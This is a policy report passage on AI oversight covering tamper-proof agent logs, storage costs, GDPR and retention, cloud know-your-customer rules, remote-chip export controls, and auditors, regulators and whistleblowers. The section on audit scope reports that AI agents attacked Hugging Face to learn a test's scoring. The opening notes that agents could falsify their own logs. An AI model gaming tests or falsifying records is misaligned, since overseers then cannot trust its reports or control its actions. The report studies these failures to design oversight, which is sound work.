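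The chain will preserve false entries as well as true ones, so agents should not write their own logs. Separate software that carries out the agent's requests should record them in storage that the agent cannot change. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

### What logs cost

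Suppose a law made a chatbot company keep every conversation for six months, which no current law does. A billion conversations a day at 10 kilobytes each would take up

1,000,000,000 × 10 KB × 180 days = 1.8 petabytes, or 1.8 million gigabytes.

At a typical cloud storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, the company would pay $36,000 a month, less than the monthly cost of a few engineers.

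Agents produce longer records because they read documents and call many tools. At one megabyte per task, a billion tasks a day would take up 180 petabytes and cost $3.6 million a month, or about $43 million a year. That would be a noticeable expense, but a company with that many tasks would probably have revenue in the tens of billions. Ten million tasks a day would cost $36,000 a month, the same as the conversations. Archive storage costs about a twentieth as much, but retrieving a file can take hours.

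Using the logs costs more than storing them. Some cloud databases charge about $5 for each terabyte that a search reads. At that price, searching all the conversations once would cost about $9,000, and searching the 180 petabytes of agent records once would cost about $900,000. Companies can avoid most of this by indexing the logs by time, customer, model version and tool, but they have to decide in advance what they will want to search for. The draft international standard warns that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

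Human review is the largest expense. If staff read one conversation in 100,000, they would read 10,000 a day. At ten minutes each and an assumed $80 an hour, this would cost about $4 million a month, more than a hundred times the storage bill. A company that skips review to save money can still use its logs to investigate an accident, but it will get no warning beforehand. Staff who do read conversations may still miss a warning, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach.

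The cost of access control is harder to estimate. An archive of private conversations attracts hackers, curious employees and police. The company would have to limit who can open it, require a reason for each search, and log the searches. These measures need permanent staff, whatever the size of the archive.

### Privacy and deletion

The GDPR limits how much personal data organisations may keep and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it, and in many cases when the person asks. It makes an exception for data that must be kept by law, but data-protection law takes precedence over the AI Act's retention rule. Because each law partly defers to the other, a company with personal data in its logs has to judge what it needs to keep, and a regulator may later disagree.

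A company can also delete a user's conversations on request without removing records from a hash chain, which would break every later link. It stores each conversation separately and puts only its fingerprint in the chain, so the chain still works after the conversation is erased. Someone could guess a short message and check the guess against its fingerprint, so the software should mix a random number into each fingerprint and erase that number along with the message.

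Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, do not want the developer to keep their data. OpenAI and other developers offer approved customers "zero data retention" and do not store their prompts or the model's answers. Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control, so in a high-risk system the duty to keep the content would fall on the customer. An authority investigating a fault that affected 500 customers might then have to ask each of them for its logs.

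OpenAI faced the opposite demand in May 2025, when Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered it to preserve all the ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. News publishers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted the output as evidence. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days, but not those of enterprise customers or customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises, but the district judge upheld it in June. In October the court approved an agreement that ended the duty from 26 September, although OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. Wang also ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

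OpenAI kept nearly everything for more than four months at short notice, so mass retention is technically feasible. But the case also showed that opponents in court can obtain whatever a company keeps, which gives companies a reason to keep as little as possible.

The best compromise is probably to keep different data for different periods. A record of the time, model version, tool, permission and result might take up half a kilobyte per conversation. Five years of these records would fill about 0.9 petabytes, half the space needed for six months of full conversations. The company could delete the text after a few weeks unless an alert, complaint or incident gave it a reason to keep a conversation. But reviewers would lose the text of harmful conversations that nobody had noticed in time.

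### Models that other people run

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer receives no record of what it does. Some companies also run licensed models on their own computers. Article 12 still applies to a firm that builds a high-risk system on an open-weight model and sells it in the EU, because that firm becomes the system's provider. The firm must build logging into the system, and its customers must keep the logs that they control.

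The logging duty does not cover a criminal who runs the model at home. Developers could ship open-weight models with software that keeps logs by default, but users could switch the logging off or run the weights with other software. Logging rules can therefore help investigators with accidents at identifiable organisations, but they will do little about deliberate misuse of open models.

### The five tests

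Logging has the simplest trigger of the duties, because software can record each action without anyone judging its importance. How long to keep the logs is less certain. A rejected applicant might learn only after eight months that others had similar complaints, and by then a company that followed the six-month minimum could have deleted the evidence. CEN's draft would address this for irreversible harms by requiring that logs be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

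Log data are available wherever a company runs its own AI system, but there is still no common format for them. The draft international standard includes a data structure only as an example, so two companies could both comply with logs that no inspector could search together. This is a smaller problem than it would be for incident reports, because authorities will mostly investigate one company at a time.

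Authorities can manage the work of reviewing logs because they don't routinely receive them. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, an authority can request access to a provider's logs but must give its reasons. It would then need staff who can write search queries and interpret the results, though one specialist could handle several cases at once.

Finding actions missing from a log requires a second source. A hash chain reveals changes to records but not activity that the software never logged, like the transactions that TD Bank left out of its monitoring. An inspector could compare the agent's log with records that other systems already produce, such as the mail server's count of emails sent. If the server shows 5,000 rejection emails and the log shows 4,200, 800 actions are missing. An inspector could also submit a fictitious application and check whether the log records how the agent handled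 it.

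## Can cloud providers identify who trains large models?

A cloud provider can easily identify a company that rents enough chips to train a frontier model, because the bill would exceed $100 million. It is much harder to find out who ultimately controls that company and what it uses the chips for. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty is therefore practical if it covers a few very large customers and asks mainly for facts that providers already hold, but the American proposals so far have asked for more than that.

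### The 2024 proposal

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The order targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, launch attacks from them and disappear before investigators can trace them. Commerce asked for comments that September, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024).

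In October 2023, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI safety in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The checks would apply to customers who rent enough computing power to train the most capable models. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that officials could adjust, clear rules on records, reports on high-risk customers and a government office able to run the scheme. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same month, told the Commerce Department to require reports when foreign customers train powerful models.

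BIS's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined the two aims. It would apply to American companies that rent out computing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Each provider would need a written customer identification programme. It would have to work out which customers are foreign, collect their names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and verify who they are. For customers that are companies, it would also have to identify the beneficial owners, including anyone with a stake of at least 25%.

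Foreign resellers, which buy capacity from an American provider and sell it on, would need programmes of the same standard. The American provider would have to obtain a reseller's programme when Commerce asked for it, and stop selling to resellers that did not comply.

Providers would also have to report within 15 days when a foreign customer's purchase could result in the training of a large AI model usable for malicious cyber activity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that this definition could cover every sufficiently large model, and that the proposal left the technical details for the Secretary of Commerce to set later. Finally, Commerce could impose "special measures" that ban or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or a whole country.

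BIS has never issued a final rule. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, the basis for the training reports, but left his own 2021 order on identity checks in place. Providers would have a year to build their programmes once the rule was final, according to Mondaq (2024). Even if BIS finished the rule in January 2027, the checks would start in January 2028, seven years after the 2021 order.

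### How many customers would a provider have to check?

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

About 32,000 chips could do this in 90 days. The table gives figures for lower thresholds, assuming $2 per chip-hour and a provider with a million such chips.

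| Training run (operations) | Chip-hours | Chips needed for 90 days | Rental cost | Most such customers at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 32,000 | $140 million | 31 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 3,200 | $14 million | 310 |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | 320 | $1.4 million | 3,100 |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | 32 | $140,000 | 31,000 |

The last column gives upper limits, because it assumes that the provider rents out every chip in lots of exactly the minimum size. The largest customers rent far more than that, and many chips do other work, so the true numbers at the top would be much lower. The work of checking customers can still grow quickly. If a thorough check took one employee a week, 31 customers would take that person about seven months, while 31,000 would take more than 600 people a year.

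The identification programme in the 2024 proposal had no such threshold. It would have covered a student abroad who rents a small server for $5 a month. The banks in GAO's study spent an average of $15 per check, which would equal three months of revenue from that student. Automated checks would cost less, but a provider might still drop such customers, as some banks have done.

### Four checks, from easy to hard

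A customer that wants 32,000 linked chips has to negotiate a contract with the cloud provider, often months ahead, because the provider must reserve or build the capacity. The provider will look into the customer's finances before it does so. The contract shows who signed it, how many chips they get, of what type, in which building and for how long. The billing system then records the hours used. The provider can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the hours used to get an upper limit on the size of any training run, without looking at the customer's data.

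*Legal identity* is the easiest thing to check. The provider can compare the contract with a company registry, a tax number and the bank account that pays the bills.

*Location* is harder to establish because it can mean several things. A company may have its registered office in Singapore, its headquarters in Shanghai and its engineers in both. Internet addresses suggest where users are, but users can route their connections through another country. With a customer this large, the provider's sales staff will usually know where their contacts work, though they may never meet the people who use the chips.

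Identifying who has *ultimate control* of a customer requires information from outside the provider. Ownership can run through several companies in several countries, and a nominee may hold shares for someone else. Under a 25% ownership threshold, a company with five equal owners would have none to name, although one might still count as controlling it. American providers cannot look up the owners of American companies in the federal register, since the Treasury has exempted those companies from it. Export rules often depend on control. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for sending chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but it still presumes it will refuse them to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A supplier that misses a Chinese parent company could therefore ship chips to a buyer whom BIS would normally refuse.

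*Purpose of use* is the hardest thing to check. The bill for thousands of chips is the same whether the customer is training a new model or running an existing chatbot. The provider can often use network traffic to distinguish the two, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, while a chatbot mostly uses small groups of chips. But the provider cannot tell from traffic whether the model is for designing medicines or for hacking. To find out, it would have to rely on the customer's answer or inspect the customer's data and code, which cloud contracts generally promise not to do.

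A duty to report large rentals needs only the first of these checks and the provider's billing records. The 2024 proposal's training reports would have needed all four. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that cloud providers log all access and usage, tie it to verified identities and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified. The paper presents this as a natural extension of KYC's success in finance. But cloud providers mostly see how much computing power their customers use, while banks see the transactions they check.

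### Why renting a chip is not an export

US export controls apply when goods, software or technology move to another country or another user. A customer who rents a chip in a distant data centre sends it instructions and receives the results, but the chip stays where it is. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud is not subject to the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not legally buy one of Nvidia's best processors could still rent time on one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains.

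In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access much as it controls shipments. It had not become law when Commerce acted on its own in November. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. Gottheimer said the aim was to stop adversaries from "simply renting what they can't buy", according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), from the news agency IANS. But the bill would only let providers report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily, so a provider that never looked for misuse would break no rule.

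### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November, Commerce closed part of the gap without changing the definition of an export. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the control still applies to the chip, but it now depends on whom the data centre serves. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one.

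The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each. An H200 chip is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the threshold also applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's work between them.

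The rule also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect ownership. In effect, it imposes a KYC duty on foreign cloud companies, which the United States can do because they need American chips. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

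Two features will make the rule harder to run. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers, so a data centre operator must judge what its customer is doing with the chips. Customers can switch the same chips from ranking products to training a language model. The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States, since chips that stay in the country are not exports. A Chinese company renting chips in Virginia would fall under the unfinished 2024 proposal instead.

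Even within its scope, the rule is meant to keep computing power from particular countries. It does not require anyone to report a training run, and Commerce would not learn from it that a French or Brazilian company had trained a very large model.

### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Nobody has published a reliable total, but some cases are documented. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Some named Amazon's cloud but bought access through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for an account that gave it access to Nvidia chips that China could not import. At $2 per chip-hour, this would buy 14,000 chip-hours, about one five-thousandth of what a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs.

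*The Wall Street Journal* reported a larger case in June 2025. Four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives of training data and used about 300 rented servers there. At eight chips per server, that is 2,400 chips, which could perform about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The run would have stayed below the threshold in the American state laws and the lower one in the EU's AI Act, but 2,400 chips is far above the new limit of about 760. Stan reports that US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over its handling of Nvidia chips, but that suspicion concerns the hardware.

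These customers mostly did what the law then allowed, so the cases provide little evidence of how many would lie to a provider that asked. They show that a single threshold cannot serve every purpose. A government can use a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations to notice new frontier models, but to deny computing power to a rival it needs a much lower one, such as the one BIS set. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips running for 90 days perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, one-fortieth of 10²⁶.

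### What one provider cannot see

A customer can divide its purchases among several providers so that none sees a large total. Splitting one training run across distant data centres simultaneously is technically difficult, but a customer can use them one after another. Providers' reports could reveal this if the reporting threshold were well below the level that concerns officials. If two providers each reported 6 × 10²⁵ operations for the same customer, Commerce could add these to get 1.2 × 10²⁶, but only if both reports identified the customer in the same way.

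Resellers also hide customers. Amazon would have seen the Chinese intermediary's account, but not necessarily the university buying through it. This is a good reason for the 2024 proposal to cover resellers, although the American provider would have to rely on records made by a foreign company that profits from the sale.

A duty that covers only American providers does not apply to foreign cloud companies. The November rule covers foreign companies that use chips made with American technology, but not those that use chips made without it. Some of the largest developers, including Google, Meta and xAI, own the data centres where they train, so no independent provider can report them. The state laws still cover such developers in the United States, because those laws apply to a developer wherever it trains.

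The most lasting weakness is that developers need less computing power each year to reach the same ability. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the amount needed for a given level of performance in language models was falling about threefold a year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Officials could lower the threshold to match, which would raise the ceiling in the table from 31 customers to 310, then to 3,100 about two years later. Or they could keep the threshold fixed and watch only the newest and largest models, while the abilities that worried them in 2026 became available below it. Egan and Heim's adjustable threshold allows either choice. A fixed threshold is probably enough for a scheme meant to warn of new dangers.

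### Industry's objections

Cloud companies objected that checks would drive foreign customers to rivals that don't check. This is a serious problem for a rule that covers every foreign account, since many companies rent out ordinary servers. It matters less for a run that needs 32,000 linked chips, because few companies can supply them and most of those depend on American suppliers. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to seek agreement with other countries and to exempt customers who are far from the frontier.

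Another objection was that hackers would get past the checks with stolen identities, and many would. But a stolen passport is not much help to someone who must negotiate a $140 million contract and pay for it through a bank that has done its own checks. The objection is strongest against the original purpose of the 2021 order, catching people who rent small servers for a few days.

Privacy is a better argument against purpose checks. Customers put trade secrets and personal data on rented machines, and a provider that inspected this data would lose business and might break European law. A report that lists only the customer, the chips and the hours avoids most of these problems, though it would still show how much computing power a company is buying, which rivals would like to know.

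The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) criticised Commerce's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that the Biden administration issued in its last days, as poorly calibrated and drafted without formal industry consultation. The criticism concerned chip exports, not cloud checks, and BIS has since formally withdrawn the rule. Still, the complaint about consultation would apply to the November rule, which took effect two months before the deadline for comments. The 2024 proposal had two rounds of comments but has produced no rule. Consultation would probably have exposed the difficulty with the recommender exemption, so the government's speed may lead to later corrections. Morrison Foerster already expects disputes over what the November rule says about the legality of earlier deployments.

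### The five tests

The trigger works if the law defines it by quantity. A rule such as "any customer that uses more than 7 million AI chip-hours in 90 days" would resemble the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, and software could apply it to the billing records. The trigger fails if staff must decide whether a model could help hackers. The November rule is in between. It depends on what the supplier knows, but US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot protect itself by refusing to ask.

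Cloud providers already have data on their customers' identities and how much compute they use. Their data on who ultimately controls a customer will be incomplete, and they will mostly have to rely on the customer's own account of what the compute is for.

Reports have no common form and lack a shared customer number. Banks and traders already use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that distinguishes companies with similar names. If every report included it, officials could add up a customer's purchases from several providers. Adopting it would cost little compared with contracts of this size.

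The agency that would receive the reports is a weaker point. The Commerce office behind the 2024 proposal was new and had until then done relatively little enforcement, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. BIS must now run a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to BIS (2026). It may also receive a rush of licence applications before 17 February. Reports on training runs above 10²⁵ operations would be a much lighter burden. There would probably be a few hundred a quarter at most, and a small team could read them all.

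Officials can detect unreported customers unusually well because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and know who bought them. If a provider has bought 200,000 chips and reports no large customers for a year, an official can ask how the chips are being used. Sales records will not show who is using a chip, or where it went if the first buyer resold it. To find out, an inspector would have to visit the data centre, which in another country usually requires the host government's consent.

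## Who can check that companies comply?

Government inspectors, independent auditors and a company's own employees can all check whether an AI developer complies with the law, but as of December 2026 none of them is well placed to do so. American state agencies receive reports but have little power to verify them, the first compulsory audits start in 2028, and the new whistleblower rules cover only some employees.

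### What each check can find

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. For several of those years, EY accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee as proof that the cash existed and did not ask the bank. The German financial regulator, BaFin, had legal powers that EY lacked, but it filed a criminal complaint against the *Financial Times* journalists reporting on the company. The journalists' documents came from Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office.

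An inspector can demand records that a company would rather not show, arrive without warning and compare one company with another. During one inspection, British drug inspectors found 80,000 reports that Roche had not assessed. But inspectors visit rarely and have many companies to cover.

An auditor has more time and returns every year, so an audit can test whether procedures work in practice. For example, the auditor might pick ten model updates and look for proof that someone ran the promised tests before each one. But auditors normally see only what their contract covers.

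An employee may know things that nobody wrote down, such as why a manager dismissed an alert, and can report them the same day. But most employees see only their own part of the company, and an official who receives a tip still needs an inspector or auditor to confirm it.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party to audit it each year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

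The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce them. A lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The act sets a date for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit, so the first summaries may not appear until late 2028 or later.

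The audit covers only the section of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section, so an auditor who came across an unreported incident might have no obligation to mention it. The developer also writes the framework, so the auditor will mostly check whether the developer has kept its own promises.

Developers can make auditors read documents on the premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for anyone to review the auditor's work later. Developers will probably also press auditors to word their findings cautiously. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, warns that audit findings could guide regulators and be used as evidence in lawsuits.

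### California's registers and recommendations

California considered requiring audits before Illinois did. According to Mission Local, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required annual audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several later bills that lost their audit clauses, including SB 53. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, with the results going to the Attorney General. Business groups had told legislators that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent".

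In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to build that field. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one. Doing so may give a company some protection in court, because an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

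AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on the register may sell audits of compliance with California law. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also reports that legislators weakened the bill. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the enacted version bars them only during the audit.

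California went further on 18 November, when the Governor's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). State standards would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audit, because auditors could then judge a company by rules it had not written.

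| Measure | What it provides | Must developers have an audit? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Yearly audit of large frontier developers | Yes | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | State criteria for expert auditors | No | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Register of auditors | No | January 2029 |
| California recommendations | Independent testing at every stage | Yes, if enacted | Needs legislation |
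| "Great American AI Act" | Audits twice a year by federally licensed auditors | Yes, if enacted | Discussion draft |

### New York City's bias audits

New York City already requires some AI audits, but few employers have published one. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such software only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

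The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the software's selection rate for one group divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American officials commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports (from fewer than 5% of the employers) and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it gives employers wide discretion over whether it applies to them.

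The city's rules cover software only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's decision, for instance when its score counts for more than any other factor. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score less weight and publish no audit. Outsiders can't distinguish this employer from one that uses no software or one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results had decided that the law did not cover them.

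In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring software. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department. Relying on complaints was a poor choice anyway, since applicants seldom know that software has rejected them.

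The audits can also miss bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises city guidance that appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and even different employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a driving job, and the same numbers apply for a reception job. The software selects 50 men and 25 women as drivers, and 25 men and 50 women as receptionists. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5 for the less favoured sex. Merging the jobs gives 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women selected, so the ratio is 1. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an audit firm that sells software for complying with the law, also identify unreliable data and the choice of demographic groups as problems.

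Illinois avoids the worst of this problem. Its thresholds are numerical, and from January 2027 large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, so a missing company will be easy to notice. But developers still have discretion over whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, and a state that receives no reports will have the same difficulty as Wright's students.

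### Who sets an auditor's scope

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They concluded that the agents under investigation had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

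OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They could therefore describe the agents' behaviour almost hour by hour but not judge whether the staff who let the tests continue after the June alert had followed company rules.

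OpenAI had no legal duty to admit anyone, and it was more open than these limits suggest. The original plan was for two days on site, but when the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice and supplied more transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the scope and terms of the work. But METR printed its own statement that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

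METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its researchers acknowledged that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their editing and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but investigators who depend on invitations have a reason to be gentle even if they are unpaid.

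The law should therefore set a minimum scope that companies cannot narrow. For a serious incident, it would run from the first warning to the final fix and include the safeguards and the managers' decisions. The Illinois act fixes the scope of its yearly audit, and the auditor could examine a company's internal governance, which METR could not. But the developer chooses and justifies the redactions. Illinois could easily improve on this by having the auditor state whether the redactions hide anything important. Anthropic has proposed something similar, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

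### Who would do the audits, and who would pay?

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that Illinois requires AI developers to be audited, but there is no licence, register or disciplinary board for the auditors. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but would have to build expertise in frontier models. Evaluation labs have that expertise, but they test models rather than audit compliance, and many have research ties with the developers. Both writers run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from a larger auditing profession.

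They also overstate the act when they argue that it forbids such research ties. The act bans a "financial interest" without defining the term, and a joint research project need not create one. It is less clear whether $400,000 of free model access would count.

Illinois will not need many auditors. If six companies each needed ten people for two months a year, the work would occupy about ten people full-time. But in such a small market, audit firms would depend heavily on each client. If three firms shared six clients, each would lose about half its audit income when one client left, so it would hesitate to sign a damaging report.

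The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative on a random half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, although 59% did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid.

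Illinois could copy most of this design. The state will already charge large developers a share of the cost of running the act, so the agency could choose the auditors and pay them from the same fees. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators. Both the Illinois act and SB 813 let a company pay its own examiner.

### Regulators' staff and powers

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, about half as many as Ireland's data protection authority has now. Only some of the AI Office's staff supervised general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of these models, test the models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

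The British and American institutes have expertise, but they test models by agreement with the developers and cannot force a company to cooperate. The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is much smaller, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal 2024.

The Illinois act does not set the agency's headcount or budget. The agency estimates its own costs, which developers' fees will cover. California charges no such fee, so its emergency services office must compete for money in the state budget. The Illinois act also does not expressly allow the agency to enter premises or question staff. The Attorney General can sue over a violation, but would first need to learn of it.

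Inspecting so few companies would not take a large staff. If five inspectors spent eight weeks a year at each of ten developers, the work would take 400 person-weeks, or about nine full-time employees. Hiring people who can follow a developer's technical evidence would be harder, since the developers want the same people and can pay them far more.

### Employees who speak up

In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. The California and Illinois laws now ban contracts and policies that stop "covered employees" from reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who noticed strange traffic between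 AI agents might not be covered, although general whistleblower laws may still apply.

Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Developers must update the employee who made a report every month and show the reports to directors every quarter, except directors who are accused. The act is weaker on retaliation, which is not on its list of finable violations. It also gives individuals no right to sue, so an employee who lost a job would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. KPMG's comparison indicates that only the California law lets covered employees seek a court order and recover their legal fees. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

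Some AI company employees are willing to speak publicly. According to Mission Local, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. But signing a public letter with 1,000 colleagues is safer than reporting one's own manager, and a dated account of a skipped test would be more useful to officials than such a letter.

### The five tests

It is easy to tell when an audit is due, because that depends only on the calendar and the size of the company and its models. Most of the data an auditor needs are inside the company, and the Illinois act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The act does not expressly mention interviews or direct access to the models. The federal draft would improve on this by guaranteeing access to personnel as well as records.

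Illinois specifies what an audit report must contain but not how an auditor should reach a conclusion. "Generally accepted auditing standards" exist for financial accounts, not for the safety of frontier models, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same company had substantially complied. California's criteria may help, but they might not be published until the day the Illinois duty begins.

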